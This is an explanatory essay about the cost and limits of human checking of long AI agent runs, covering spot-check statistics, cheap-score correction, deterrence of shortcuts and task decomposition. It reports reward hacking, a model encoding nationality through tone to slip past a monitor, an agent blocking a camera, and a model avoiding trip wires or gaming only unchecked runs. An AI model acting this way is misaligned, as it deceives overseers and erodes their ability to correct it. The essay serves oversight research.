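The crossover date would be much later if developers trained only on delegated work that agents already do fairly reliably. The rough curves through OpenAI's success rates put the 80% horizon for such work at about 16 minutes in October. That horizon was growing slowly, as Naam stresses, doubling every one and a half to two years. On those figures, $2 million would be enough until the late 2030s or early 2040s. The estimate is very fragile because the 80% figures lie outside OpenAI's data. It also assumes training only on work that agents mostly get right, which would leave people with no say over how agents behave on the longer tasks they attempt.

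### When one check takes too long

More money can pay for more evaluators, but it can't make each one read faster. When tasks reach 1,000 hours, a check at a ratio of 0.2 takes 200 hours, or five working weeks. In the example, tasks reach that length in June 2028 at the faster pace and December 2029 at the slower one. If the agent works nine times as fast as a person, as in the earlier reading estimate, it finishes the task in under five days.

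A thousand evaluators working at once could finish a round in those five weeks. At the faster pace, the horizon would grow by about a quarter, so their verdicts would still apply to a model close to the current one. With only 100 evaluators, the round would take 50 weeks and the horizon would grow about ninefold.

Suppose the developer is willing to wait at most $M$ months for a verdict, and that a full-time evaluator works 167 hours a month. The longest task that one person can check in time is $167M/r$ hours, and agents reach it at

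$$t_{\text{delay}} = t_0 + D \log_2 \frac{167\,M}{r L_0}$$

This formula does not include the budget, hourly pay or number of checks. With a three-month wait, the limit is about 2,500 hours, which agents would reach in November 2028 or September 2030. A thousand checks of that length cost $100 million, so a developer with $200 million would reach this limit before spending its budget. The larger budget could cover tasks of up to 5,000 hours, but one check of a task that long would take a person six months. At the faster pace, the horizon would grow about threefold during that time.

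The delay limit arrives sooner if people read whole runs. At a ratio of 1, a three-month wait allows tasks of only about 500 hours, which agents would reach in February 2028 at the faster pace. Several people could share the reading, but this saves time only to the extent that they can judge their parts separately, and each of them also has to learn what the whole project is for.

Slow checks also give a developer fewer chances to correct the training. Meta collected human feedback for Llama 2 in weekly batches. If each check took five weeks, and each batch had to reflect what the model had learned from the last, there could be only about ten batches a year.

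The acceptable delay in checking depends on how much models change. A six-month-old verdict is still useful if a new model makes the same mistakes as the old one. But if training has taught the new model another way to exploit the reward model, evaluators checking the old model's runs won't see it.

### A model with a budget for each task

Catalini and colleagues apply a similar comparison to the whole economy. They list every task in order of how hard it is to automate, from $i = 0$ to $i = 1$, and give each one two costs:

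$$c_A(i) = \frac{i}{K_C}, \qquad c_H(i) = w\,\frac{t_{fb}(i)}{S_{nm}}$$

The first is the cost of having an agent do the task, which falls as computing power and reusable knowledge (together $K_C$) increase. The second is the cost of having a person verify the result. It depends on the expert's pay $w$, the time $t_{fb}$ before it becomes clear whether the work was good, and the expert's experience $S_{nm}$, since experienced people can often judge work before its outcome is known.

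Using an agent is worthwhile when $c_A$ is below the wage $w$. A task counts as verifiable only while $c_H$ is below the per-task verification budget $B$, the most anyone will pay to check it. The closest equivalent in the crossover example is $2,000 per check, which is the $2 million divided by 1,000 checks.

The crossover formula counts only the cost of hours worked. Catalini and colleagues add a cost for the time before the outcome is known, because someone has to take responsibility for the result until then. A compiler reveals an error in milliseconds, but a venture capital investment may take years to succeed or fail, so an hour's review of it can be very expensive in their model. Delay is also a problem in training, since a reward based on the eventual result would arrive years after the run.

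From these costs, the model derives the share of tasks that agents can do economically, $m_A$, and the share that people can afford to verify, $m_H$. The difference between them is the measurability gap:

$$\Delta m = m_A - m_H, \qquad m_A = \min\{1,\, wK_C\}$$

The proof by Catalini and colleagues supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that this gap is "structurally widening". As $K_C$ grows, $m_A$ rises until it reaches 1, while nothing in the formula for $c_H$ makes $m_H$ rise too. If people can verify 40% of tasks, for example, the gap is 0.3 when agents can do 70% of tasks and 0.6 when agents can do all of them. After that, it widens only if verification gets worse.

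The proof also holds institutions fixed, including the verification budget. If the time before the truth is known rises in proportion to how hard a task is to automate, doubling the budget in the example would double the verifiable share to 80% and reduce the final gap to 0.2. Catalini and colleagues prove that a larger budget, more practice for experts or faster feedback can each narrow the gap, and they state that a bad outcome is not inevitable. The gap widens only if computing power grows faster than those remedies, much as crossover comes only if the checking required grows faster than the budget.

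A more serious objection is that the model uses the same budget $B$ for every task, even though, according to the paper, $B$ may reflect the task's economic value. Longer tasks are usually worth more. At $200 an hour, an agent doing a 1,000-hour job replaces $200,000 of labour, and a check at a ratio of 0.2 costs $40,000. For a ten-hour job, the figures are $2,000 and $400. The check costs a fifth of the labour saved in both cases, so a customer who can afford to check the short job can also afford to check the long one.

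If budgets grow in this way, longer tasks don't have to widen the gap for work that customers pay for. But when training tasks are exercises whose results nobody buys, the developer has to justify the checks by how much they improve the model, and a 1,000-hour exercise doesn't necessarily teach it a hundred times as much as a ten-hour one.

Verification could also become more expensive because experts lose their skills. In the model, people gain experience by doing ordinary work or by deliberate practice, and lose it at a steady rate $d$. If they spend time $T_m$ on work and $T_{sim}$ on practice, their experience settles at

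$$S_{nm}^* = \frac{T_m + T_{sim}}{d}$$

When agents take over ordinary work, $T_m$ falls. If experts lose half their work to agents and get no other practice, their experience eventually halves and, at the same pay, each check costs twice as much. This danger is plausible, and it would widen the gap even after agents could do every task. But in the crossover formula, doubling the cost brings the date forward by only one doubling time, or 3.6 months at the faster pace. Over the next few years, growth in task length would matter far more than the loss of skill.

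When agents can do every task, the verifiable share in the core model equals $m_H$, which stays above zero as long as some people keep enough experience to verify some tasks within the budget. One passage of the paper says the share must fall to zero because the volume of agents' work grows without limit, but the core model does not imply this, because volume does not enter its condition for whether a task is verifiable. Volume matters when one pool of experts has to check everything, and the crossover formula accounts for this through the number of checks.

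Catalini and colleagues also point out that experts' corrections and reviews become training data, which makes the same work cheaper to automate. The crossover formula omits this effect because it treats growth in task length as independent of what developers spend on checks. In feedback-based training, the checks contribute to that growth. Agents' tasks can keep getting longer without human checks where software can score the results. But on work that only people can judge, progress might slow once developers can't afford enough checks, and tasks would then take longer than the formula predicts to outgrow the checking budget.

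## Checking only a sample of the work

People can save time by checking only some runs, or by reading only some steps of each run. The share they examine is the spot-checking rate. Feedback-based training already relies on samples, so the number of checks in the crossover formula is already a sample size. Sampling therefore delays the crossover date only if a smaller sample is enough.

### Checking some runs in full

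Suppose a share $f$ of runs contains a certain fault, and anyone who checks a faulty run finds it. A randomly chosen run is free of the fault with probability $1-f$, so the chance of finding the fault at least once in $n$ checks is

$$P = 1-(1-f)^n$$

If 1% of runs have a fault, checking 299 runs gives a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty run. So if all 299 are clean, a reviewer can rule out a fault rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% or more takes 2,995 clean checks. The total number of runs hardly matters, so a clean sample of 299 gives about the same assurance for ten million runs as for ten thousand.

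Fault rates vary widely in practice. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) cites a study in which 10.7% of successful coding runs had a deficient process, such as retrying blindly or never verifying the result. Reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the task properly, seems to be rarer. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), which describes the training of two language models, reports confirmed reward hacking in less than 2% of runs throughout training. The table gives the cost of finding faults at these and lower rates, assuming pay of $200 an hour and a checking ratio of 0.2, as in the crossover example.

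| Share of runs with the fault | Checks for a 95% chance of finding it | Cost for 27-hour tasks | Cost for 1,000-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7% | 27 | $29,000 | $1.1 million |
| 2% | 149 | $161,000 | $6 million |
| 1% | 299 | $323,000 | $12 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $3.2 million | $120 million |

If a fault shows only in the steps an agent took, people have to read the whole run, which costs about five times as much. As tasks get longer, the number of checks stays the same but each one takes longer. If tasks keep getting longer at METR's latest pace, $2 million would pay for 299 checks a round until about September 2027, roughly six months longer than it would pay for 1,000.

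Reviewers also miss faults. If they catch only a share $d$ of the faulty runs, $f$ in the formula becomes $fd$. In the experiment with the fictional place on a CV, people who looked only at the agent's output judged correctly in 1 case out of 10. If $d$ were 0.1, ruling out a 1% fault rate would take 2,995 clean checks instead of 299. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tracking the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, which gives a direct estimate of $d$.

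Rare faults can also cluster. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) reports an audit of 4,352 runs that confirmed four cases of reward hacking, all from repeated attempts at one task. A random sample of 299 runs would have had about a one in four chance of including at least one of them. The formula still works if the sample is random across all runs, but not if reviewers check many attempts at a few tasks, because they could easily leave out the one task with the loophole. Once they find one case, they can look for others among the remaining attempts at the same task.

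### Reading some steps of every run

Reading a random tenth of a run's steps takes about a tenth as long as reading all of them, but has only a 10% chance of finding a fault confined to one step. Suppose 1% of runs contain such a fault. Reading 100 runs in full covers about as many steps as reading a random tenth of the steps in each of 1,000 runs, and each approach finds one fault on average. The second takes longer in practice, because the reader has to learn what 1,000 runs were for instead of 100.

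Step sampling works better for faults that show up in several steps. If a fault is recognisable in any of five steps, reading a random tenth of the steps finds it 41% of the time, about four times as often as spending the same reading time on whole runs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents and found that a typical error passed through about five links before the run failed.

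However, a step may look harmless on its own. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The two actions that mattered, the renaming and the misdirected message, were the only ones of its 98 that changed anything outside the agent. A reviewer reading ten actions at random would have a 19% chance of seeing at least one of them. A reviewer who started with the actions that changed shared systems would see both right away.

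That rule would have helped little with the 95 failed runs, because the agents changed no shared or outside system in 92 of them. Most of the errors in those runs were wrong decisions or invented facts. In the larger of the study's two collections, half of the errors occurred in the first 18% of the run, so reading the early steps would have been a better rule. These positions are approximate because an AI model labeled them. Among runs that also had a human label, the two labels were within one step of each other 59% of the time.

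### What a sample adds to the training signal

Checks in feedback-based training supply the reward as well as finding faults. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a form of training in which an agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of its attempts but must do well on all of them. The simplest approach, learning only from the scored attempts, is usually very slow. The paper proposes testing whether an agent that sees its reward on a random 10% of attempts can learn nearly as fast as one that always sees it.

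Random sampling doesn't make each human check more informative. If people score $n$ randomly chosen runs and the scores have variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of their average is $\sigma^2/n$, regardless of how many runs go unscored. Checking 1,000 runs out of a million therefore gives about as much information as producing only 1,000 runs and checking them all. To need fewer checks, a developer has to learn something from the unchecked runs, which requires a way to score them that takes little human time.

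*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of a cleaning robot whose true reward is a person's detailed inspection of the room. Asking the person whether the room is clean takes less effort, and looking for visible dirt takes even less. The robot can learn mainly from these easier checks if occasional detailed inspections show when they are reliable.

### Correcting a cheap score with human checks

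Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method for combining a few human judgments with many cheap scores. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed that it gives valid confidence intervals without any assumptions about how the cheap scores were produced. Let $g$ be the cheap score of a run, such as a reward model's score, and $y$ the human score. With $U$ unchecked runs and $n$ checked ones, the estimate of the average human score is

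$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{U}\sum_{\text{unchecked}} g_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{checked}} (y_j - g_j)$$

The first term is the average automated score, and the second corrects its average error. Suppose the automated scores average 0.80 on the unchecked runs. On the checked runs, they average 0.81 and the human scores average 0.71, so the automated scores are 0.10 too high on average and the corrected estimate is 0.70.

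The method can also give the cheap score less weight when it is a poor guide. With the best weight, and far more unchecked runs than checked ones, the number of human checks needed for a given precision is

$$n_{\text{with cheap score}} = (1-\rho^2)\, n_{\text{human only}}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the proxy and human scores. At a correlation of 0.9, humans need to do only 19% of the checks. Each halving of human hours delays the point when tasks outrun human checking time by one doubling time, so this saving delays it by 2.4 doubling times.

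| Correlation with human scores | Share of checks still needed | Doublings gained | Delay at 3.6 months | Delay at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.4 | 1.5 months | 3 months |
| 0.7 | 51% | 1.0 | 3.5 months | 7 months |
| 0.9 | 19% | 2.4 | 9 months | 17 months |
| 0.95 | 10% | 3.4 | 12 months | 24 months |

In the crossover example, a correlation of 0.9 would reduce a round from 1,000 checks to 190. At the faster pace, the $2 million budget would then last until November 2027 instead of February. This calculation may count part of the saving twice. The estimate of 1,000 checks already includes some of the benefit of a good cheap score, because it assumes that a reward model has learned most of what it needs from short tasks.

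The human checks are still essential. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) tested the method on comparisons of machine translation systems. Intervals computed from one AI-based score alone should have contained the true difference 95% of the time, but did so only about 30% of the time. Correcting them with human scores brought the figure close to 95%.

A correlation of 0.9 is also hard to reach. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if an AI judge giving pass-or-fail verdicts is right no more often than the evaluated model succeeds, the squared correlation is at most 0.5. The best possible correction then halves the number of human checks, which gains one doubling. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could cut the checks to a quarter. By the same formula, a judge must make at most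 38% as many mistakes as the model to cut them to 19%. The limit of one doubling may not apply where judging a task is much easier than doing it, or where the developer has trained a specialised judge.

A judge that often agrees with people may not reduce the number of runs they need to check. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of runs, and a judge passes a random 90% of them without looking. The judge's pass rate matches the agent's success rate, and its verdicts are correct 82% of the time, but they contain no information about individual runs, so people still have just as many to check.

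Disagreement among people lowers the correlation further. GDPval's automated grader agreed with experts on 66% of comparisons. If wins and losses were equally common, that rate would give a correlation of 0.32 and save only 10% of the checks. Experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. If their disagreements were random errors, even a perfect grader would have a correlation of only 0.65 with a single expert's verdicts, which would save 42% of the checks, or 0.8 doublings. On work this hard to judge, the table's last two rows are unattainable.

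### From an average to a reward

Prediction-powered inference estimates an average, but training needs a reward for each run. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, apply the same correction to a loss function, the measure of error that training minimises. The corrected loss equals the true one on average. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024) uses a related correction in training language models. For a single run, one version of the corrected reward is

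$$R = g + \frac{C}{q}\,(y-g)$$

where $q$ is the spot-checking rate and $C$ is 1 if a person checked the run and 0 otherwise. Suppose people check 10% of runs, and a certain shortcut gets a cheap score of 0.9 but a human score of 0.2. An unchecked run with the shortcut earns 0.9, and a checked one earns $0.9 - 10 \times 0.7 = -6.1$. The average is 0.2, the score that people would have given it. The correct reward thus arrives as many small overpayments and a few very large deductions, which makes training noisy when checks are rare or the cheap score is often wrong.

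The correlation must also hold as the model learns to exploit the automated score's errors. *hacktrace* (2026), which tests a detector of shortcuts in code, concludes that a detector used to penalise a model in training must keep producing meaningful scores as the model changes. Developers therefore need new human checks in every round, both to correct the scores and to remeasure the correlation.

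### Choosing which runs to check

Developers can get more from each check by choosing runs that are likely to be informative. In *Signals*, Chen, Hafeez and Paracha (2026) chose runs using warning signs that software can detect without an AI model, such as repeated tool calls or a user rephrasing a request. Three annotators, who did not know how each run had been chosen, found that 82% of these runs suggested a way to improve the agent, compared with 54% of randomly chosen runs. Each check was therefore about 1.5 times as productive, a gain of 0.6 doublings. The study covered only 100 runs per method, and a run that gives a developer an idea may not improve a reward model.

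Some developers focus their checks on the runs where cheating would earn the highest reward. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes audits every one to three days, each covering 10,000 to 100,000 runs in 147 training environments. Software scans the runs for warning signs, such as attempts to read the grader's files. The auditors then examine the three best-scoring runs in each environment, 441 in all, by rebuilding the finished work from its edit history and testing what it does. If training is about to reinforce an exploit, the runs that use it are likely to be among the top scorers.

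Others send people the cases that are hard for software to judge. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety benchmark, sends runs to human review when its AI judges disagree or have low confidence. This uses people's time well on borderline cases, but if all the judges share a blind spot, they will agree confidently and no person will see the run. hamel.dev's *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, a practitioner's guide, warns that classifiers favour the kinds of problems they can already detect, and recommends including some random runs in every batch.

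Concentrating checks on runs that software flags finds more faulty runs, but is likely to miss those the software didn't flag. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs are faulty, and software flags 500 runs, including 80 of the faulty ones. People check half of the flagged runs and 1% of the others, 345 runs in all. They find about 40 faulty runs, compared with three or four in a random sample of that size. But they have only an 18% chance of finding any of the 20 faulty runs that the software missed.

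Faults are also overrepresented in the chosen sample, appearing in about 12% of checked runs but only 1% of all runs. The developer can correct for this by weighting each checked run by the inverse of its chance of selection (2 for a flagged run and 100 for any other). *Harness-Bench* (2026) deliberately oversamples runs that fell short of full marks and records the selection probabilities needed for this correction.

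### Learning when every reward has a cost

*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that decides when to see its reward and takes a fixed penalty each time it does. The agent should look when the information is likely to improve its later choices by more than the penalty. In the simplest case, where the agent chooses repeatedly among the same few options, the best strategy is to look for a while and then stop, because the information is less useful when fewer choices remain.

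The agent should also never use an observation to learn the value of something it can't avoid. Every game of chess starts from the same position, so knowing its value doesn't help a player choose a move. Similarly, if every run starts by opening the same files, checking that step doesn't help the developer tell good runs from bad ones. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) gives the opposite case, in which the agent chooses between two paths at the start. Every later reward is then relevant to that choice and worth observing.

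Learning is harder when each observation of a reward carries a penalty, even with a good strategy. Krueger and colleagues measure the loss compared with an agent that knows the best option from the start. Over $n$ choices, the worst-case loss grows as $n^{2/3}$ with the penalty and as $n^{1/2}$ without it. Ignoring constant factors, that is 10,000 against 1,000 after a million choices. A short-sighted agent does badly because a single observation rarely changes its choice, so it stops observing rewards too early. The analysis assumes that the reward arrives immediately and that the options stay the same. Neither is true of training on long tasks, where a check can take weeks and new kinds of behaviour keep appearing, so developers can't simply stop checking after an initial period.

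Work on monitored Markov decision processes distinguishes an unseen reward from a reward of zero. A Markov decision process is a standard model of an agent whose actions move it between states and earn rewards, and in the monitored version the agent sees the reward only some of the time. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who leaves. The agent no longer sees a reward, but the task and the scores the supervisor would have given are unchanged.

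Standard learning methods can fail in this setting. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes an agent that can see what coins are worth only after pressing a button, which carries a small penalty. Many learning methods assume that anything unknown is valuable, to encourage exploration. An agent trained this way assumes both coins are equally good and sees no reason to accept the penalty, so it never presses the button and takes the nearer, less valuable coin. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) uses a learned reward model to fill in unseen rewards, but notes that the problem is hopeless if the rewards are never observable. This would apply to long runs that nobody ever checks, unless judgments of shorter runs carry over to them.

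### When random checks deter shortcuts

Random checks can discourage a shortcut even in runs that nobody checks, much as ticket inspections discourage fare-dodging. Suppose honest runs earn a reward of 1 with probability $h$, and runs that take a shortcut earn it with a higher probability $s$. People check a share $q$ of runs, and each check exposes a shortcut with probability $d$. An exposed run loses its reward and also pays a penalty $P$. Honest work then earns more on average when

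$$qd > \frac{s-h}{s+P}$$

At the 50% time horizon, honest runs succeed half the time. If the shortcut always works and there is no penalty, people have to expose half of all shortcuts to deter them. A penalty of 4 lowers that share to a tenth, and a penalty of 49 lowers it to a hundredth. On easier tasks, where honest runs succeed 90% of the time, exposing a tenth is enough without any penalty. Spot checks therefore deter shortcuts least on the hard tasks that are most useful for training.

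Developers can't always make up for rare checks with larger penalties. Some training methods compare a group of runs on the same task and express each reward as the number of standard deviations from the group's average. In a group of 16, no run can be more than 3.9 standard deviations below average, however large its penalty. Developers can instead train only on the checked runs so that unchecked shortcuts aren't rewarded, but then the model can't learn from the unchecked runs.

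*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses this kind of group comparison when rewards are unreliable. In its model, bad solutions die out as long as good ones are more likely to be rewarded, and random errors only slow this down. If bad solutions are more likely to be rewarded, they take over. Training a small model on Python programming tasks with artificial errors in the reward showed the same threshold. Imperfect random checks can therefore work, provided they expose enough shortcuts that honest work remains more likely to be rewarded.

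Deterrence fails if the model can tell which runs people will check. Training then rewards honest work in those runs and shortcuts in the others. Even if 299 checks find no problems, people can't infer from them how the model behaves in the other runs. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* raises a similar concern about trip wires, which are planted opportunities to misbehave that alert the developer if an agent takes them. A capable agent might recognise and avoid them while still doing harm in less obvious ways.

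Choosing runs at random after they finish gives the model no direct clue about which ones people will check. But if people check only runs with known warning signs, the model can learn to avoid those signs. Choosing runs by risk finds more faults now but may teach the model to hide them, which is another reason to keep part of the sample random.

Checks also don't deter faults that the checker can't see. In a test reported in *BenchShield* (2026), an AI judge saw the task, the agent's trajectory and the result, but not the grader's code or the records of how the reward was produced. It missed 65% of the reward-hacking runs and flagged 62.5% of the legitimate ones. Penalising the flagged runs would have punished legitimate runs more often than reward hacking, so checking more runs this way would have made the training signal worse. A person might read the same trajectory more skilfully but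 still wouldn't see the grader's code or the reward records. Checking more runs could help only if developers gave the checker access to them.

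## Splitting long tasks into parts that people can judge

A person who reads a random tenth of an agent's steps may not understand what those steps were for. Decomposition means splitting a long task into shorter parts, each of which someone can judge without reading the rest. For example, a developer might split a month's work on a program into functions, each with a stated purpose. People can then judge the functions one at a time, though someone also has to judge whether they work together.

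### Splitting shortens the wait more than the work

If checking a task of length $L$ takes $aL^\beta$ hours, checking it as $k$ equal parts takes

$$k \cdot a\left(\frac{L}{k}\right)^{\beta} = aL^{\beta}\,k^{1-\beta}$$

When $\beta$, the exponent that relates checking time to task length, is 1, the last factor is also 1, so splitting saves no checking hours. It adds some, because people also have to check how the parts fit together. The delay still falls, because several people can work at once. Ten people, each doing a tenth of the work, can finish a five-week check in half a week.

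Suppose a developer splits a 1,024-hour task into four parts, then splits each of those into four, and so on for five rounds of splitting. The bottom level has 1,024 parts of one hour each. Above them are 341 joints, where four smaller parts combine into a larger one. Together, the one-hour parts and the joints make 1,365 nodes to check, and a single path from top to bottom has six nodes. The table uses an assumed checking time of 12 minutes per node, which is a checking ratio of 0.2 for a one-hour part.

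| β | Checking the task whole | Checking every node | Checking one path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 51 hours | 273 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 1 | 205 hours | 273 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 1.2 | 819 hours | 273 hours | 1.2 hours |

Checking every node saves time only if $\beta$ is above 1. Even then, some of the saving may not be real, because people who check the parts separately skip the interactions between them. They then have to catch any faults in those interactions when they check how the parts fit together.

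Twelve minutes is also an optimistic estimate for checking the upper joints, where each part represents weeks of work. If checking a joint takes a fifth as long as checking all the work below it, each level adds 41 hours. The total is then 410 hours, twice as long as checking the whole task without splitting it.

The 2025 experiment *When Should Users Check?* also suggests that splitting a task adds checking work. Each partway check was 38% shorter than a single check at the end, so two of them take 24% longer in total.

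The large savings come from leaving most parts unchecked. At $200 an hour, checking the whole task costs $41,000 and checking one path costs $240. Making the task four times longer adds one 12-minute check to the path, so if one path were enough, human checks would stay affordable at any realistic task length. With the slower joints, checking a path takes 55 hours, most of them spent at the top. That would delay the crossover date by only about seven months at METR's latest pace.

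A path chosen at random reaches a single faulty part once in 1,024 tries. A guide who picks the right branch 90% of the time at each level reaches it 59% of the time. To save checking time, a developer therefore needs either a good guide or a model that learns from the checked parts how to handle the others.

### Helpers trained on easier judgments

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed splitting the evaluation instead of the task, using a method called recursive reward modelling. People first train an agent on work they can judge without help. That agent then helps them judge the work of a more capable agent, which helps them judge the next.

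Their main example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every judgment would take people far too long, so one helper summarises the plot, another checks the grammar, and others report on the characters or the flow of the prose. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and people can train the helpers with ordinary feedback.

The split has to cover everything that matters. If no helper checks whether the plot makes sense, the novelist can earn full reward for a plot that doesn't. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose how to divide the evaluation and another point out what the proposal omits. They left open whether mistakes by the early helpers would grow at each stage or training could correct them.

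Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tried a related method in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). They trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise books, mostly novels, that averaged more than 100,000 words. Software cut each book into short passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book. People wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's summaries, but they saw only the short text that the model was summarising at that point.

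A person took more than 12 hours to read a whole book and another hour to write a summary, which together is over 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks took. The time people spent on about 100,000 labels would have covered at most 2,000 whole books. Cutting the time per label fiftyfold offsets 5.6 doublings of task length, or about 20 months of growth at METR's latest pace.

People saved time by judging only some of the parts. Reading a passage took about 2.5 minutes, so 12 hours is enough for roughly 290 passages, and people who judged every passage in a book would have saved no reading time. The model learned from a sample of parts and applied what it learned to others. One version, trained only on the opening section of each book (usually 10 to 13 passages and the summary that combined them), did about as well on whole books as versions trained on every level. This gives some hope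 that feedback on short tasks carries over to long ones, although summarising a group of summaries is much like summarising a passage, while the parts of an agent's task can differ far more.

For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries out of seven. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored six and over 15% scored five, but the model's average was well below that of human summaries, and many of its summaries read like lists of events. Whole-book summaries scored lower than the model's work on any of the smaller tasks, because errors at each level carried into the next. People judging the upper levels compared each summary with the summaries beneath it rather than with the book, so they could easily miss an error from a lower level.

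GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, so novels had to be split for the model as well as for the people judging its work. Current models can take in a whole novel at once, but people still need 12 hours to read one.

### Rewarding one step at a time

A long piece of reasoning divides naturally into steps. A single reward at the end doesn't show which steps deserved it. Under step-by-step supervision, people mark individual steps, and a reward model learns to score the rest. Uesato and colleagues proposed this in 2022, and Lightman and colleagues studied it further in 2023. It doesn't reduce reading time, but someone who works through a 20-step solution provides 20 judgments instead of one, and can mark down a bad method that happened to reach the right answer.

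Marking every step does not stop an agent from using an innocent-looking step to set up an easy reward later. Reinforcement learning normally makes an action more likely if high rewards follow it, even many steps afterwards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, removed that incentive. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$ that maximises

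$$r(s_i,a_i) + \mathbb{E}\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,a_j)$$

where $r$ is the reward for a step and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. MONA drops the sum and maximises only

$$r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgment of how useful the step will be for the rest of the task. The agent can still follow a long plan, but only because the overseer approves each step. Training never rewards a step for what actually happens afterwards.

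Researchers at Google DeepMind compared ordinary reinforcement learning with MONA, using the same scores for each step. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An AI judge scored whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second step easy. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a better set of hidden tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better code.

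In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided each case from its rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's finances did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A person checking either step alone would probably have found nothing wrong. The model trained with MONA did not learn to do this, and its decisions were about as good as they could be without using nationality.

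A third test used a simple grid game, where the agent could earn extra reward by blocking a camera. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block it, and MONA agents did not.

The loan model's trick returned when the researchers based approval on results. After each rewrite, a fixed copy of the model finished the task, and the quality of the copy's decision set the approval. The overseer therefore has to judge whether a step looks sensible before seeing its results. People can approve a step without waiting for the run to end, but they still have to make just as many judgments. They also need some knowledge of the whole plan to predict how useful a step will be.

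MONA cannot prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that returns the answers the tests expect. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step the largest unit that overseers can evaluate accurately. They also expect some loss of ability, because overseers won't approve a good move if they can't see its point. They did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, which they thought developers could still monitor in simpler ways. The evidence for long agent runs is limited, since both language-model experiments had only two steps.

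### Faults that no single part contains

People who see only one part can misread it. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand. The chapter makes clear that this is for a dance, but OpenAI's model saw only the passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also worried about clues in mystery novels that matter only later, and about love or resentment that builds through details too small to appear in any chapter summary. Similarly, someone checking the agent-built features one at a time would miss the failures that occurred only in combination.

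In autumn 2018, the research organisation Ought tested how much people can do without context. Goldhaber and Evans describe the experiment in *Solving math problems by relay*. 103 volunteer programmers worked on mathematical programming problems, spending ten minutes on each before passing their notes and code to the next person. A programmer working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The volunteers started 40 problems and solved four, spending 48 hours in total. On one problem, a faulty line of code remained at the end of a chain of 41 people because none could understand enough of the program in ten minutes to find it.

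Goldhaber and Evans caution that the volunteers were inexperienced, that many problems had only short chains, and that they made no rigorous comparison with people working alone. One participant later commented that some notes ran to ten pages and took the whole ten minutes to read. Progress was easiest when the previous person had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, but finding a bug usually required understanding the whole problem.

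Exploratory work is also hard to split, because its parts often become clear only after someone has done much of it. A developer can cut the record of a finished bug hunt into hour-long pieces, but an hour from the middle may make little sense without the hours before it. MONA has a related difficulty, because an overseer may not see the value of an odd experiment until the result is in.

Ought (2020) then had people judge work instead of doing it. An expert read a whole film review and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw only one step of the argument and estimated how likely that step was to hold. A claim passed only if every step passed.

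The test used 49 claims, about half of them true. With settings chosen afterwards to keep false approvals rare, judges were 55% accurate when they saw only the claim, 65% when they also saw quotations, and 69% when the argument included both quotations and smaller claims. Under two other settings, accuracy with the smaller claims fell to 59% and 55%, so the method was at best slightly useful. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step.

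Judges often erred by overlooking missing evidence. Under one setting, this happened with eight of the nine false claims that passed. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread despite a ban in China. The supporting steps showed that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad it was spreading, but not that the politics was the reason. The review instead praised the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could only quote from the review, and so had no way to point out the gap. Similarly, every step the refund agent took was correct, but it skipped its eligibility check.

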